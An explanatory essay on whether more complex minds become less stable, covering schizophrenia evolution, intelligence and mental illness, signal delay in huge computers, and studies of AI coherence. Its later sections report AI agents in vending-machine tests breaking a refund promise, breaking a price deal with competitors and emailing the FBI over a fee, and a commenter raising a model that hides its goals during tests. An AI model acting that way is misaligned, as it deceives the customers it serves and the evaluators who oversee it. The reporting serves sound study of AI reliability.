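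Suppose people have a score for some mental trait. Someone who scores 0 has 1.5 children on average, and each point up to 10 adds 0.05, so someone who scores 10 has two. Anyone who scores above 10 becomes ill and has only one. In every 100 people, 38 have the average score, 24 score one point above it, six score two points above and one scores three points above. The same numbers of people score one, two and three points below the average.

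| Average score | People above 10 | Average number of children |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 1.85 |
| 8 | 1% | 1.89 |
| 9 | 7% | 1.88 |
| 10 | 31% | 1.67 |

Natural selection would push the average towards 8, even though one person in a hundred would then become ill. The small gain to the other 99 outweighs that person's loss. With an average of 7, people would be healthier but have slightly fewer children.

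Nesse applied this idea to schizophrenia, an illness in which people may hear voices or hold false beliefs that no evidence can change. About 1% of people develop it at some point in their lives. Schizophrenia is highly heritable, and people with it tend to have fewer children, so we would expect natural selection to have made it rarer.

Mitteroecker and Merola produced the first mathematical version of the theory in *The cliff edge model of the evolution of schizophrenia* (2024), which the psychiatrist Awais Aftab explains in *Schizophrenia Is the Price We Pay for Minds Poised Near the Edge of a Cliff*. If schizophrenia halves the number of children a person has and its genes don't benefit anyone else, it should become half as common in about 180 generations and a tenth as common in about 560. But for it to stay at 1%, healthy people who are one standard deviation higher on the underlying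 trait would need to have only about 1.35% more children.

Such a weak effect makes the theory plausible but hard to test, because almost anything else that affects family size could hide it. The theory also leaves open what the trait is. Nesse has suggested a tendency to find meaning in other people's small gestures, which might be useful up to a point and then turn into paranoia. A mind with more of this tendency doesn't obviously have more parts, or more varied or interdependent ones, so even if the cliff-edge model is correct, it might not show that complexity causes schizophrenia.

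### What genes and brain scans show

If Mitteroecker and Merola's model is right, healthy people with more genetic risk of schizophrenia should have slightly more children. According to Aftab, Escott-Price and colleagues studied more than 32,000 people in UK Biobank, a large health research project, and found a very small effect in this direction, especially among women. They thought the effect was too small to explain why schizophrenia persists, but Mitteroecker and Merola argue that it is about the size their model predicts.

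Lawn, Sallis and colleagues (2019), in *Schizophrenia risk and reproductive success*, used a larger sample from the same project, with more than 330,000 people, and found no clear effect of genetic risk on number of children. They used genetic variants, which people have from conception, to separate the effects of genetic risk from those of upbringing and illness. Doubling the odds of schizophrenia was associated with 0.003 more children (95% interval −0.003 to 0.009). Genetic risk did increase people's number of sexual partners. This fits another theory, discussed in *Reduced Fertility in Patients' Families Is Consistent with the Sexual Selection Model*, that mild forms of the same traits make people more creative and more attractive to partners.

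The study by Lawn and colleagues is weaker evidence against the cliff-edge model than it seems. If 1% of people develop schizophrenia, doubling someone's risk takes a shift of about 0.27 standard deviations in the underlying trait. People in the sample had 1.8 children on average, so a benefit of 1.35% per standard deviation would give someone with doubled risk about 0.007 more children. That lies inside the study's confidence interval, so the study can't distinguish a benefit of the predicted size from no benefit.

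Family size in modern Britain may also be a poor guide to the past, because people there can use contraception and rarely lose a child. Hunt, Ready and Jaeggi (2026) point out in *Evolutionary research on mental health in non-industrialized contexts* that researchers have done very little work of this kind in societies that live more like our ancestors.

Other researchers have looked for signs of past selection in genes. An early study, described in Scientific American's *It's No Delusion*, reported that selection had favoured 28 of 76 gene variations linked to schizophrenia. Such findings have not held up well. Aftab's follow-up article, *The evolutionary genetics of schizophrenia*, cites later research that found selection acting against the risk variants, with little sign that it had ever favoured them. In the University of Melbourne's *The evolution of schizophrenia*, Chenxing Liu, who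 led one of these studies, said that the genetic part of the disorder could in theory disappear if evolution continued for long enough.

Nesse himself now prefers a different explanation of schizophrenia. The cliff-edge model needs a specific trait that becomes more useful as it increases, until it suddenly causes harm, and he can't see one for schizophrenia. In *Evolutionary psychiatry* (Nesse, 2023), he compares the disorder to the back pain people get because their ancestors began to walk upright. When humans came to depend on language and culture, selection may have strongly favoured genes that improved the capacity for both, even if the same genes slightly disrupted older parts of the brain.

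This explanation would make schizophrenia a harmful side effect of rapid change. Selection could gradually reduce the damage without making people less intelligent, just as walking could become less painful without our going back to four legs. The findings of Liu and others fit this explanation better, because variants that raise the risk of schizophrenia tend to be older than those that protect against it.

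Comparisons with chimpanzees also suggest a link between schizophrenia and recent brain evolution. In 2019, Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues used brain scans to find which connections differ between humans and chimpanzees. These connections overlapped with those that are abnormal in people with schizophrenia. The researchers found the same overlap in three more groups of patients, but not in seven other psychiatric and neurological disorders, including major depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder. *Keeping the balance* reports a similar overlap between the genetic changes behind human brain evolution and the parts of the genome involved in schizophrenia and autism.

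This pattern is absent in the other disorders, so coincidence is less likely. But the overlap doesn't show that the new connections cause schizophrenia, since the illness or its treatment may affect these connections more than others. Every human brain has them, and about 99% of people never develop the disorder, so if the connections make humans vulnerable, something else must determine who becomes ill.

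### Whether intelligent people have more mental illness

Many people believe that very intelligent people are more likely to become mentally ill. A survey of American Mensa, a society for people who score in the top 2% on an intelligence test, seems to support this. In 2018, Ruth Karpinski and colleagues published answers from 3,715 members. Of these, 26.7% reported a diagnosed mood disorder, such as depression or bipolar disorder, and 20% reported a diagnosed anxiety disorder. The study compared these rates with national figures of around 10% for each.

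This survey's weakness is that most people who could join Mensa don't, and members could choose whether to answer. Suppose 100,000 people are intelligent enough to join and 10% of them have had a mood disorder, the same share as in the whole population. If 1% of the healthy people and 3% of those who have been ill join and answer, the survey will get 900 answers from the first group and 300 from the second. It will then show a rate of 25%, even though intelligence has no effect in this example. People might join because they feel lonely or out of place, and members with a diagnosis may be more interested in a survey about health.

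Camille Williams and colleagues found the opposite for anxiety in data from UK Biobank. They compared 16,137 people whose intelligence test scores were at least two standard deviations above the British average with 236,273 people whose scores were closer to it. The highly intelligent group had about 31% lower odds of general anxiety and about a third lower odds of post-traumatic stress disorder. They found no clear difference in the other mental disorders they examined.

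This comparison is much better, because both groups came from the same project, and that project didn't select people for intelligence. But UK Biobank depends on volunteers, who tend to be healthier and better educated than the general population. People with a severe illness are less likely to take part, so the project is more informative about anxiety than about schizophrenia.

Swedish records largely avoid this problem. For decades, nearly all young men in Sweden took an intelligence test when the army called them up. Kenneth Kendler and colleagues linked the scores of about 1.2 million of these men to later hospital records. The risk of schizophrenia fell as intelligence rose, across the whole range of scores. On average, the risk was 3.8% higher for each IQ point lower, which would make the risk at an IQ of 85 about 1.75 times the risk at 100. Early stages of the illness might have lowered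 some men's scores before diagnosis, but the pattern was similar when the researchers left out cases that began within five years of the test.

The evidence on bipolar disorder, in which people have periods of depression and of extreme energy or elation, is less clear. Catharine Gale and colleagues followed just over a million Swedish men for an average of 22.6 years. The risk of being hospitalized for bipolar disorder fell as intelligence rose. But among men with no other psychiatric diagnosis, the risk was highest in the least intelligent group and somewhat raised in the most intelligent group.

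Another Swedish study found a stronger effect. James MacCabe and colleagues studied the school grades of more than 700,000 men and women. Pupils with excellent grades at 16 were almost four times as likely as average pupils to be hospitalized later for bipolar disorder (95% confidence interval about two to seven times). Pupils with the worst grades also had a higher risk than average pupils. Grades reflect effort and ambition as well as intelligence, so unusual energy before the illness could raise them.

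These hospital records miss people who were never ill enough to be admitted, and the army's tests leave out women. Even so, they make a general link between high intelligence and mental illness very unlikely. Any trade-off probably affects only some forms of bipolar disorder, and it would be small in absolute terms. If 1 in 1,000 average pupils developed the disorder, four times that risk would mean 4 in 1,000 excellent pupils did.

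### Minds beyond the human range

If IQ scores follow the usual bell curve, only about 32 people in a sample of a million score above 160. At a 1% risk of schizophrenia, we would expect none or perhaps one of them to develop it. If their risk were ten times as high, we would expect about three cases, which would be hard to distinguish from chance. A sudden drop in mental stability just beyond the range of most intelligence tests could therefore go unnoticed.

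Differences in intelligence between people are also a poor substitute for differences in complexity. All healthy human brains have much the same structure, and the brain of someone with an IQ of 130 doesn't have many more parts than other brains. The Swedish data can show whether more intelligent people are more likely to become ill, but not what would happen to a mind with a thousand times as many parts. Researchers can study that question more directly in artificial systems, for example by testing whether more capable AI models behave less coherently.

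If some mental traits do have a cliff edge, its position probably depends on how brains grow and how neurons communicate. An artificial mind might have its edge somewhere else, or have none. Its designers would not have to maximise the number of its descendants. If they knew where the edge was, they could choose an average score of 7 in the earlier example, giving up a small gain to avoid the illness altogether. But they might be competing with other designers for performance, as racehorse breeders compete for speed.

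## Signal delay and the size of a single mind

An artificial mind wouldn't need blood vessels or axons, so it could avoid many of the limits on brains, but its signals would still take time to travel. Nerve signals travel at around 100 metres a second, and no signal can travel faster than light, at about 300,000 kilometres a second. A computer can therefore be much larger than a brain and have the same delays. But its parts also work much faster than neurons, so they can perform more operations during each delay.

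### Delays measured in steps

Anders Sandberg weighed these two effects in *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* (2015), a post about hypothetical planet-sized computers. He argued that what usually matters is the ratio of the signal delay to the time one part takes to do one step of its work. If signals travel at the speed of light, *c*, the longest delay in a sphere of radius R is 2R/*c*, and the average delay between two random points is 36R/(35*c*), about half as long.

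In the human brain, signal delays reach about 100 milliseconds and neurons fire up to about 100 times a second, or once every 10 milliseconds. The ratio of delay to firing interval is therefore up to about 10. Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, a billionth of a second, so a computer with one-nanosecond steps can keep its own ratio that low only if it is no more than about 3 metres across.

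| System | Longest delay | Time per step | Steps during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 100 milliseconds | 10 milliseconds | 10 |
| Computer 3 metres across | 10 nanoseconds | 1 nanosecond | 10 |
| Jupiter-sized computer (radius 70,000 km) | 0.47 seconds | 1 nanosecond | 470 million |
| Jupiter-sized computer with slow parts | 0.47 seconds | 47 milliseconds | 10 |

If each step of the fast Jupiter-sized computer lasted a second, a signal would take almost 15 years to cross it.

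A high ratio is not necessarily a fault. Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* uses the same ratio to measure how much a computer's parts work in parallel rather than one after another. By this measure, only a black hole would compute entirely one step at a time.

How much signal delay slows a computer depends on the task. Suppose a calculation has 1,000 stages, and each needs a result from the far side of the machine. The signals would take 10 microseconds in the 3-metre computer and almost eight minutes in the Jupiter-sized one. But the larger machine could run the whole calculation inside one 3-metre region and finish just as quickly. It could also use all its regions at once on a task that splits into independent pieces, such as testing a trillion chemical compounds. In *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, Bradbury similarly expects compact designs to be quickest on some problems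 and more spread-out ones to be best for the largest.

Delay therefore limits how much of a large machine can work closely together on a single thought, but it doesn't make the machine less capable than a small one.

### A planet made mostly of wiring

Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, sketched three enormous computers. One of them, Zeus, is a sphere of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 km and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. Its processing nodes are 0.3 mm across and take about a picosecond (a trillionth of a second) per step. Light crosses a node in about one step, but a typical signal between distant nodes takes about 40 billion steps.

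Each node has links to 100 others, and only 1% of these go to distant parts of the sphere. Sandberg puts the nodes in a layer at the surface, like the cortex of a brain, and runs the long links through the interior. The long links average 12,000 km. Even if such a link is only 100 nanometres wide, it takes up about 120 cubic millimetres, while a node takes up 0.027 cubic millimetres. There is one long link for every two nodes, so the links fill about 2,200 times as much space as the nodes.

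More than 99.9% of Zeus's volume is therefore taken up by communication links, and all its nodes fit in a layer 1,350 metres thick. These two figures are consistent with each other, but the paper's total of 5 × 10³⁷ nodes is inconsistent with them, because a layer that thick has room for only about 5 × 10²⁸ nodes of the stated size. The discrepancy doesn't affect the share of the volume that goes to links.

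Doubling the radius would give the machine eight times the volume but only about four times as many nodes, because each node's links would be longer. The returns diminish, but a larger machine always holds more nodes. A designer could also fit almost ten times as many nodes into a sphere of the same size by giving each node a tenth as many long links, but distant parts of the machine could then exchange less information.

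Chronos, another of the designs, is much smaller than Zeus but even less unified. It is a 100-kilometre sphere of matter denser than an atomic nucleus, and its steps are so brief that a signal takes about 3 × 10²⁰ of them to cross it. Shrinking a mind doesn't make it more unified if its parts speed up by a larger factor than the distances shrink.

### Slower parts, more layers or a small core

A large mind can keep the brain's ratio by running slowly. A Jupiter-sized one would need steps of 47 milliseconds, about five times as long as the shortest interval between a neuron's signals in Sandberg's example. Sandberg estimated that a human-like mind running at normal speed could be 30,000 km across, more than twice the diameter of the Earth, before delays began to slow it down.

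Slowing the parts, though, only gives up work they could have done while waiting for signals, which arrive no sooner. A better reason to slow down is heat. By the figures in *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, a sphere of one kind of fast circuit, without active cooling, would melt if its radius were more than about 470 metres. At 3% of full speed, the radius could be 470 kilometres, and the sphere would do about 30 million times as much computing in total. The regions that could stay in step would be about 30 times as wide, but the whole sphere would be 1,000 times as wide, so it would be less unified, with some 30,000 times as many of these regions.

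Another solution is to divide the work into layers that operate at different speeds. Sandberg points out that the human mind as a whole acts over hundreds of milliseconds, but people can react faster because lower-level systems handle much of perception and movement by themselves. He conjectures that a mind with more layers could be much larger and still feel like one mind at the top. In a Jupiter-sized machine, a 3-metre region might steer a robot, a region 300 km across might run a group of factories, and the whole machine might decide what to build next year. This is Herbert Simon's nearly decomposable structure, in which the links between modules are weak, in this case because signals take so long to travel between them.

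Human brains may already do something similar. In *The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size*, Hänggi, Jäncke and colleagues found that larger brains favour connections within each half over connections between the halves. Other researchers had predicted this 20 years earlier, reasoning that each half would specialise to compensate for the longer delays in larger brains. But the pattern could also arise because long connections need more space and energy.

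den Otter (1998), in *Re: Lilliputian Posthumians*, suggested a simpler design, in which a giant brain runs its essential self on a small part of its mass and uses the rest as a backup or an "unconscious". If the core of a Jupiter-sized brain were at the centre, it could retrieve a memory from the surface in about half a second, which is quicker than people often manage with a name. But the part that thinks would be no larger than it is in a small machine.

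### Whether delay would cause madness

In a large, fast mind, distant regions have to make many decisions before signals can pass between them. One region may start to dismantle a telescope that another has just decided to use. This is an ordinary mistake if the regions resolve the conflict once their messages arrive. It would be madness only if they kept undoing each other's work after exchanging all the relevant information.

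Delay can cause a more persistent problem when one part tries to control another. *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018) compares this to steering a boat, where someone who reacts too slowly turns too far one way and then too far the other.

For example, suppose a region on one side of the Jupiter-sized machine controls the temperature on the other side. A temperature reading takes 0.47 seconds to arrive, and the response takes another 0.47 seconds to get back. The region adjusts the cooling in proportion to the last error it received. In the standard equation for this kind of control, the temperature swings further and further from its target if the correction rate multiplied by the total delay is more than π/2, or about 1.57. Here, that happens if the region corrects errors at a rate that would clear them in less than about 0.6 seconds.

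Faster processors would not help, because the information would be just as old when it arrived. But the mind could correct errors more gently, or let a closer region control the temperature. Delay therefore limits how quickly a mind can control its distant parts, but a mind of any size can avoid such swings if it stays within that limit.

### One mind or many

A mind whose parts rarely exchange signals might work well and still not be a single mind. Paul Hughes raised this problem in an online discussion, and Clemmensen (1997) quoted and answered him in *Re: goo prophylaxis*. Hughes argued that if a mind had several centres, each would keep changing while signals travelled between them, until their wills and outlooks were too different to belong to one being. He thought this made a planet-wide mind with one identity very complicated and a star-spanning one impossible.

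Clemmensen replied that light crosses a star in about the time a nerve signal takes to cross a brain. This underestimates the delay in a star, since light takes more than four seconds to cross the Sun, but the comparison works for a planet the size of the Earth. He added that a human mind may consist of many interacting parts and still count as one intelligence.

Bennett (2026), in *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness*, proposes a precise limit on the size of a single conscious mind. He assumes that the ingredients of a conscious moment, such as a sight and a feeling, must all be physically present at one instant. The parts that carry them must also be able to exchange signals in both directions before the moment ends. The largest possible diameter is then

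D = κ*v*θ

Here *v* is the speed of the signals, θ is the length of the moment, and κ depends on how the parts are connected. It is 1 if they communicate through a central hub and ½ if every pair must communicate directly. With signals at 10 metres a second and a moment of 50 milliseconds, a mind with a hub could be 50 centimetres across, about three times the length of a human brain. With signals at the speed of light, it could be 15,000 km across. Anything larger would need longer moments, or it would become what Bennett calls "a bigger committee".

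The formula follows from Bennett's assumptions, but they are disputable, and his paper has not been peer reviewed. He cites evidence that people become conscious of an image when distant brain areas synchronise, but acknowledges that this doesn't prove his case. If each ingredient only has to occur at some point during the moment, there is no limit on size. Bennett objects that an old rock might then count as conscious unless the theory adds other conditions. *Causal Event Networks* (2014) considers a similarly permissive view, on which a mind could have a "retina" several kilometres wide and take much longer than milliseconds to unify what it sees.

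There may also be no single correct number of minds. Sebo, in *Artificial Sentience and the Ethics of Connected Minds*, gives the example of two people taking a walk together. Their separate intentions fit together into a shared one, so the pair are both two agents and one agent. A Jupiter-sized machine could likewise be one agent when it plans the next century and billions of agents during any given millisecond. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* describes such a civilisation, which as a whole finds the universe moving at a convenient speed, while its individual members find it frozen.

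A growing mind that turns into a society hasn't failed, but it may lose some abilities. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a collective of many smaller intellects is especially good at tasks it can break into parts. It might do worse at an insight that requires one mind to consider everything at once. Like any other large group, a society also takes effort to coordinate and suffers control loss.

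### How distant parts could keep the same goals

Two regions can have the same goals and still get in each other's way. If both detect a power shortage and try to keep the machine running, they may draw on the same reserve and empty it. The designers could prevent this by putting one region in charge of each reserve, or by fixing in advance which region goes first, so that the regions don't need to exchange messages during the emergency.

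Hughes worried that the goals themselves would change. How serious this is depends on how often they change compared with how long messages take, so the parts can think at full speed as long as their goals change slowly. If a region of the Jupiter-sized machine revised its goals every second, a message could cross the machine only about twice between revisions, compared with about 185,000 times if it revised them once a day, which leaves plenty of time to discuss each change.

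Human institutions already work this way. Sandberg notes that constitutions change slowly, while the laws, policies and fashions built on them change faster. He warns that control fails if the layers become disconnected, and suggests that this contributed to the financial crisis, because regulators did not understand the new financial products. He also thinks that people, organisations and software can absorb only so much change at a time without losing their identity. Faster thinking uses up this "change budget" sooner, so a fast mind might have to limit how much its parts learn or redesign themselves between messages.

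Slow change is not enough if a region abandons the shared goals on purpose. Sandberg argues that an empire can't function if a rebellious province can build an army before the capital's forces arrive. A region that rebelled on one side of the Jupiter-sized machine would have 930 million steps to prepare before a response could arrive from the other side. A neighbour 3 metres away could respond after about 20 steps, so the machine would need guards in every region, much as empires gave power to local governors. But a guard with enough power to put down a rebellion could also start one, and a response from the other side would take just as long to arrive.

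## Whether more capable AI models behave less coherently

Nobody can test a Jupiter-sized mind, but researchers can compare AI models of different sizes and abilities to see whether the more capable ones are less coherent, meaning that their actions less often serve one consistent set of goals. If coherence kept falling as models improved, a sufficiently capable model might show one form of madness, constantly undoing its own work.

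### The hot mess hypothesis

In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He was questioning the common fear that a very intelligent AI with slightly wrong goals would pursue them relentlessly. He pointed out that humans seem to be the most intelligent creatures on the planet, and they constantly sabotage themselves. He also argued that complex systems are harder to control than simple ones, and that making every action serve a single goal takes a great deal of control.

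He tested the idea with 14 scientists he knew. Four of them drew up lists of AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions, 60 entries in all. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. None of them knew the hypothesis. Within each group of living creatures, institutions and AI models, the entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

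The people who ranked intelligence largely agreed with each other, but those who ranked coherence often did not. They may have understood the question differently, because it asked both how well a single fixed goal explains an entity's behaviour and how well the entity avoids undermining itself. A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong about later research, pointed out that these are different things. A thermostat may seem more coherent than Google because it pursues one simple goal and Google pursues many, even if Google's goals rarely conflict. Someone who repeatedly makes and abandons the same commitment is working against herself, and only this kind of incoherence resembles madness.

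Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and listed several ways it could mislead. A crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone and only seem less so, because people understand fewer of its actions. Very intelligent entities might also use their intelligence to make themselves more coherent.

He added that an agent can become less coherent and still achieve more. A model with 10 units of ability that applied 60% of them coherently would have six useful units, while a model with 100 units that applied only 20% of them coherently would have 20. More ability would make a model less effective only if the coherent share fell faster than ability rose, for example if doubling ability cut the share by more than half. The survey used rankings, so it cannot show how fast the share falls.

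### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced people's impressions with a measurement. The researchers, who included Sohl-Dickstein, gave AI models the same task many times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average result and the right one, and variance is how much its results differ between attempts. Error incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same error every time, and close to 1 if its errors are almost entirely inconsistent.

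On programming tasks, the researchers recorded which automatic tests each attempt passed. Suppose there is only one test, scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If a model passes on a fraction *p* of its attempts, its error is 1 − *p*, its squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*).

| Model | Attempts that pass | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
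| Weak | 1 in 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
| Average | 5 in 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Strong | 9 in 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The strong model's results vary no more than the weak model's, but it has the highest error incoherence because it makes so few errors that almost none are systematic.

With many tests, the measure also depends on how the failures are distributed among them. A model that passes each of 100 tests nine times out of ten has an error incoherence of 90%. A model that always passes 90 of the tests and always fails the other ten has the same total error, but its error incoherence is zero.

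The study tested models that were recent in the summer of 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which comes in several sizes. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, tried to fix problems in real software, and answered questions about AI safety, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. The researchers generally collected at least 30 attempts per question.

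### Longer reasoning and larger models

Error incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning a model did before answering and with the number of actions it took. This could be partly because models reason for longer about harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also split the attempts at each question into a longer half and a shorter half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but error incoherence was much higher in the longer half.

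A model may reason for longer when it is already uncertain, so this doesn't show that longer reasoning makes a model inconsistent. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved, and error incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. If length itself were the cause, a larger budget should have increased error incoherence. The researchers suspect that a larger budget helps models go back and correct their mistakes.

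Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate at every level of difficulty. Their error incoherence fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones. This rise was noisy, and the Llama3 family of models didn't show it on the general-knowledge questions.

Error incoherence can rise even as a model's answers become more consistent. Suppose that, on hard questions, a small model has a squared bias of 0.4 and a variance of 0.2, and a large model has 0.1 for each. The large model has a third as much error and half as much variance, but its error incoherence is 50% instead of 33%. Similarly, on the hardest questions, Qwen3's bias and variance both fell with model size, but variance fell more slowly.

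Incoherence rose most clearly with size in much smaller models, which the researchers trained themselves. The task was like walking to the lowest point of a valley. Each model learned to copy the steps of a simple program that always heads downhill, then took 2,048 steps by itself. As the models got larger, their bias shrank much faster than their variance, meaning that their aim improved more than their reliability. But the largest of these models had about five million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, compared with 32 billion in the study's largest Qwen3 model. The task also had only one kind of step, so it is a poor guide to what happens as a model learns more varied skills.

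Averaging several attempts makes errors less incoherent. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same, as statistical theory predicts. If a model's squared bias is 0.05 and its variance is 0.15, its error incoherence is 75%. Averaging three attempts would reduce the variance to 0.05 and error incoherence to 50%, and averaging 32 would reduce error incoherence to about 9%. Extra computing power can therefore reduce this kind of inconsistency, so it is not a fixed limit.

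### Whether the measure captures coherence

The LessWrong post argued that error incoherence has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. The critic imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, so it scores as extremely incoherent, but it almost never makes a mistake and could pursue a goal very effectively. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would score as perfectly coherent.

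Another commenter noted that acting at random is sometimes best. A good player of rock, paper, scissors varies her choices so that nobody can predict them, and a measure that treats all variation as error would give her a worse score for doing so.

A third commenter defended the study, arguing that a capable model with the wrong goal should usually fail in the same way every time, because it can identify the action that best serves that goal. Scattered errors would then be some evidence that the model has no such goal. The critic replied that a model hiding its goals could look both friendly and incoherent during a test. Even the defender thought a fair summary would call the study extremely weak evidence about much more capable AI.

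Hägele and colleagues also argued that only a tiny fraction of possible complex systems consistently pursue a fixed goal, so models won't do so without considerable effort. The critic quoted an AI model's reply that the same is true of systems that produce grammatical English. Language models do produce it, because training is not a random search. The fraction of possible systems that are coherent is therefore weak evidence of how hard coherence is to achieve, and AI companies are already putting a lot of effort into achieving it.

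One of the study's authors replied to the post and conceded part of the criticism. The author said "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what the team had measured. They had not studied how few errors models make, or whether a model's errors within a single attempt are consistent with each other. The author also accepted that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for AI safety, especially for superintelligence.

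The researchers then changed their wording. In an earlier abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI*, on the website of the machine-learning conference ICLR, they wrote that the longer models reason and act, "the more incoherent they become". In the current version, they write that the models' failures become more incoherent, and they call the measure "error-incoherence". In a revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues changed "evidence" about future failures to "a piece of evidence" and acknowledged that their method provides little information about open-ended goals or hidden objectives. In the paper's abstract, they still predict that AI will be more likely to cause industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

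A commenter on the LessWrong post distinguished relative from absolute coherence, which helps to separate these claims. Relative coherence is how well a system coordinates its parts compared with how well it could. Absolute coherence is its ability to combine many actions towards one end. Google probably had more relative coherence when it had fewer than ten employees, but it can now carry out projects that those employees could not. A student who memorises a theorem without understanding how it relates to the rest of mathematics also becomes more capable but relatively less coherent.

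Falling relative coherence is a drawback of growth, like the falling output per developer in large software teams. A complexity ceiling would require absolute coherence to fall, because only then would a more complex system lose the ability to do what a simpler one could. Error incoherence doesn't directly measure either relative or absolute coherence. Testing whether more capable models can carry out longer plans gives better evidence.

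### How errors accumulate

A long plan is difficult even for an agent that rarely makes mistakes. Suppose a plan has 100 steps, the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the plan. The chance of success is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With 1,000 steps, the chance is about 43 in a million, the same as the chance that Herbert Simon's watchmaker Tempus finishes a watch without an interruption.

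An AI agent can do much better by making several independent attempts at each step and taking a majority vote.

| Attempts per step | Chance that a step fails | Success over 100 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 37% | 69 |
| 3 | 0.03% | 97% | 2,300 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 99.9% | 70,000 |

Five attempts per step take five times as much work as one, but they allow a plan about 1,000 times as long. So if mistakes are independent, accumulating errors don't put a firm limit on the length of a plan.

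Mistakes are often not independent, since a model that misreads an instruction once may misread it every time. Suppose the agent still gets 1% of steps wrong, but at one step in 1,000 all three attempts make the same mistake. The chance of completing 100 steps then falls from 97% to about 88%, and more attempts could not raise it above about 90%. In Hägele and colleagues' terms, voting removes variance but not bias. Teams of agents have the same problem when their members make the same mistake.

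Hägele and colleagues also point out that an agent usually can't reset the world and try again. It can draft an email three times and choose the best version, but once it has sent the email, it can't take it back and see how the recipient would have responded to a different draft.

But most plans can survive some mistakes. If the agent notices and repairs nine out of ten, its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90% without voting. An agent can therefore carry out a long plan without being almost perfect, as long as it can tell when something has gone wrong.

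### Agents that run a vending machine

Some early AI agents were bad at noticing this. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had models run a simulated vending machine business. Each agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, ordered products by email, stocked the machine and set prices. None of these jobs is difficult, but a run could last 2,000 messages. The agent could see only about the last 30,000 tokens, or pieces of text, but it had tools for storing notes.

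The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with $2,218 on average over five runs. A person who tried the task once, for five hours, ended with $844. But every model had runs that went badly wrong, and the models rarely recovered. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, so it failed to stock the machine. It looked for a support team that didn't exist, declared the business closed and, when the daily fee continued, tried to contact the FBI.

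This run resembles madness, in the sense of losing contact with the facts, because the agent kept acting on a false belief that it could have corrected by checking its stock. But it is not good evidence of a complexity ceiling, because the business was simple and Backlund and Petersson found no clear relationship between breakdowns and the point at which an agent's history became too long for it to process at once.

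More capable models also didn't consistently break down earlier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 82% of each run, compared with 13% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model from the same company. But OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 50%, less than the 73% for the smaller GPT-4o mini. Results varied so widely that five runs per model are too few to conclude much from these differences.

The current version of the test is harder. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, agents run the business for a full simulated year and have to deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 ended the year with $8,017, Gemini 3 with $5,478 and GPT-5.2 with $3,591. In a test where three models ran competing machines, Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance,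 $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The results of the two tests aren't directly comparable because competition affects prices and sales.

Andon Labs, the company that created the test, estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in a year. The agents still earn far less, but an agent can earn little because it negotiates badly, even if it never loses track of what it is doing. *AutoVend* (2026), which describes a newer test of the same kind, argues that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. A year-end balance, for example, doesn't show how often an agent became confused and recovered.

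Some of the bad behaviour in the newer tests was quite coherent. It served the agents' goal of making money, whereas emailing the FBI about a $2 fee serves no goal. Claude Opus 4.6 promised a refund to a customer who had bought an expired Snickers bar, then didn't pay it, reasoning that "every dollar matters". GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon broke its word by selling below it.

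### Longer tasks

Another way to measure absolute coherence is to give models tasks of different lengths. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, most of them in software. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a much more capable model. A later METR post, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), described a correction that cut the figures for recent models by up to 20%, which still leaves Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at least 70 times as long as GPT-4's.

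If the risk of failure were the same in every minute of a task, GPT-4's horizon would imply a risk of about 18% per minute of human work, and Claude Opus 4.5's would imply about 0.2%. If more capable models were losing the ability to sustain a plan, we would expect this risk to rise instead.

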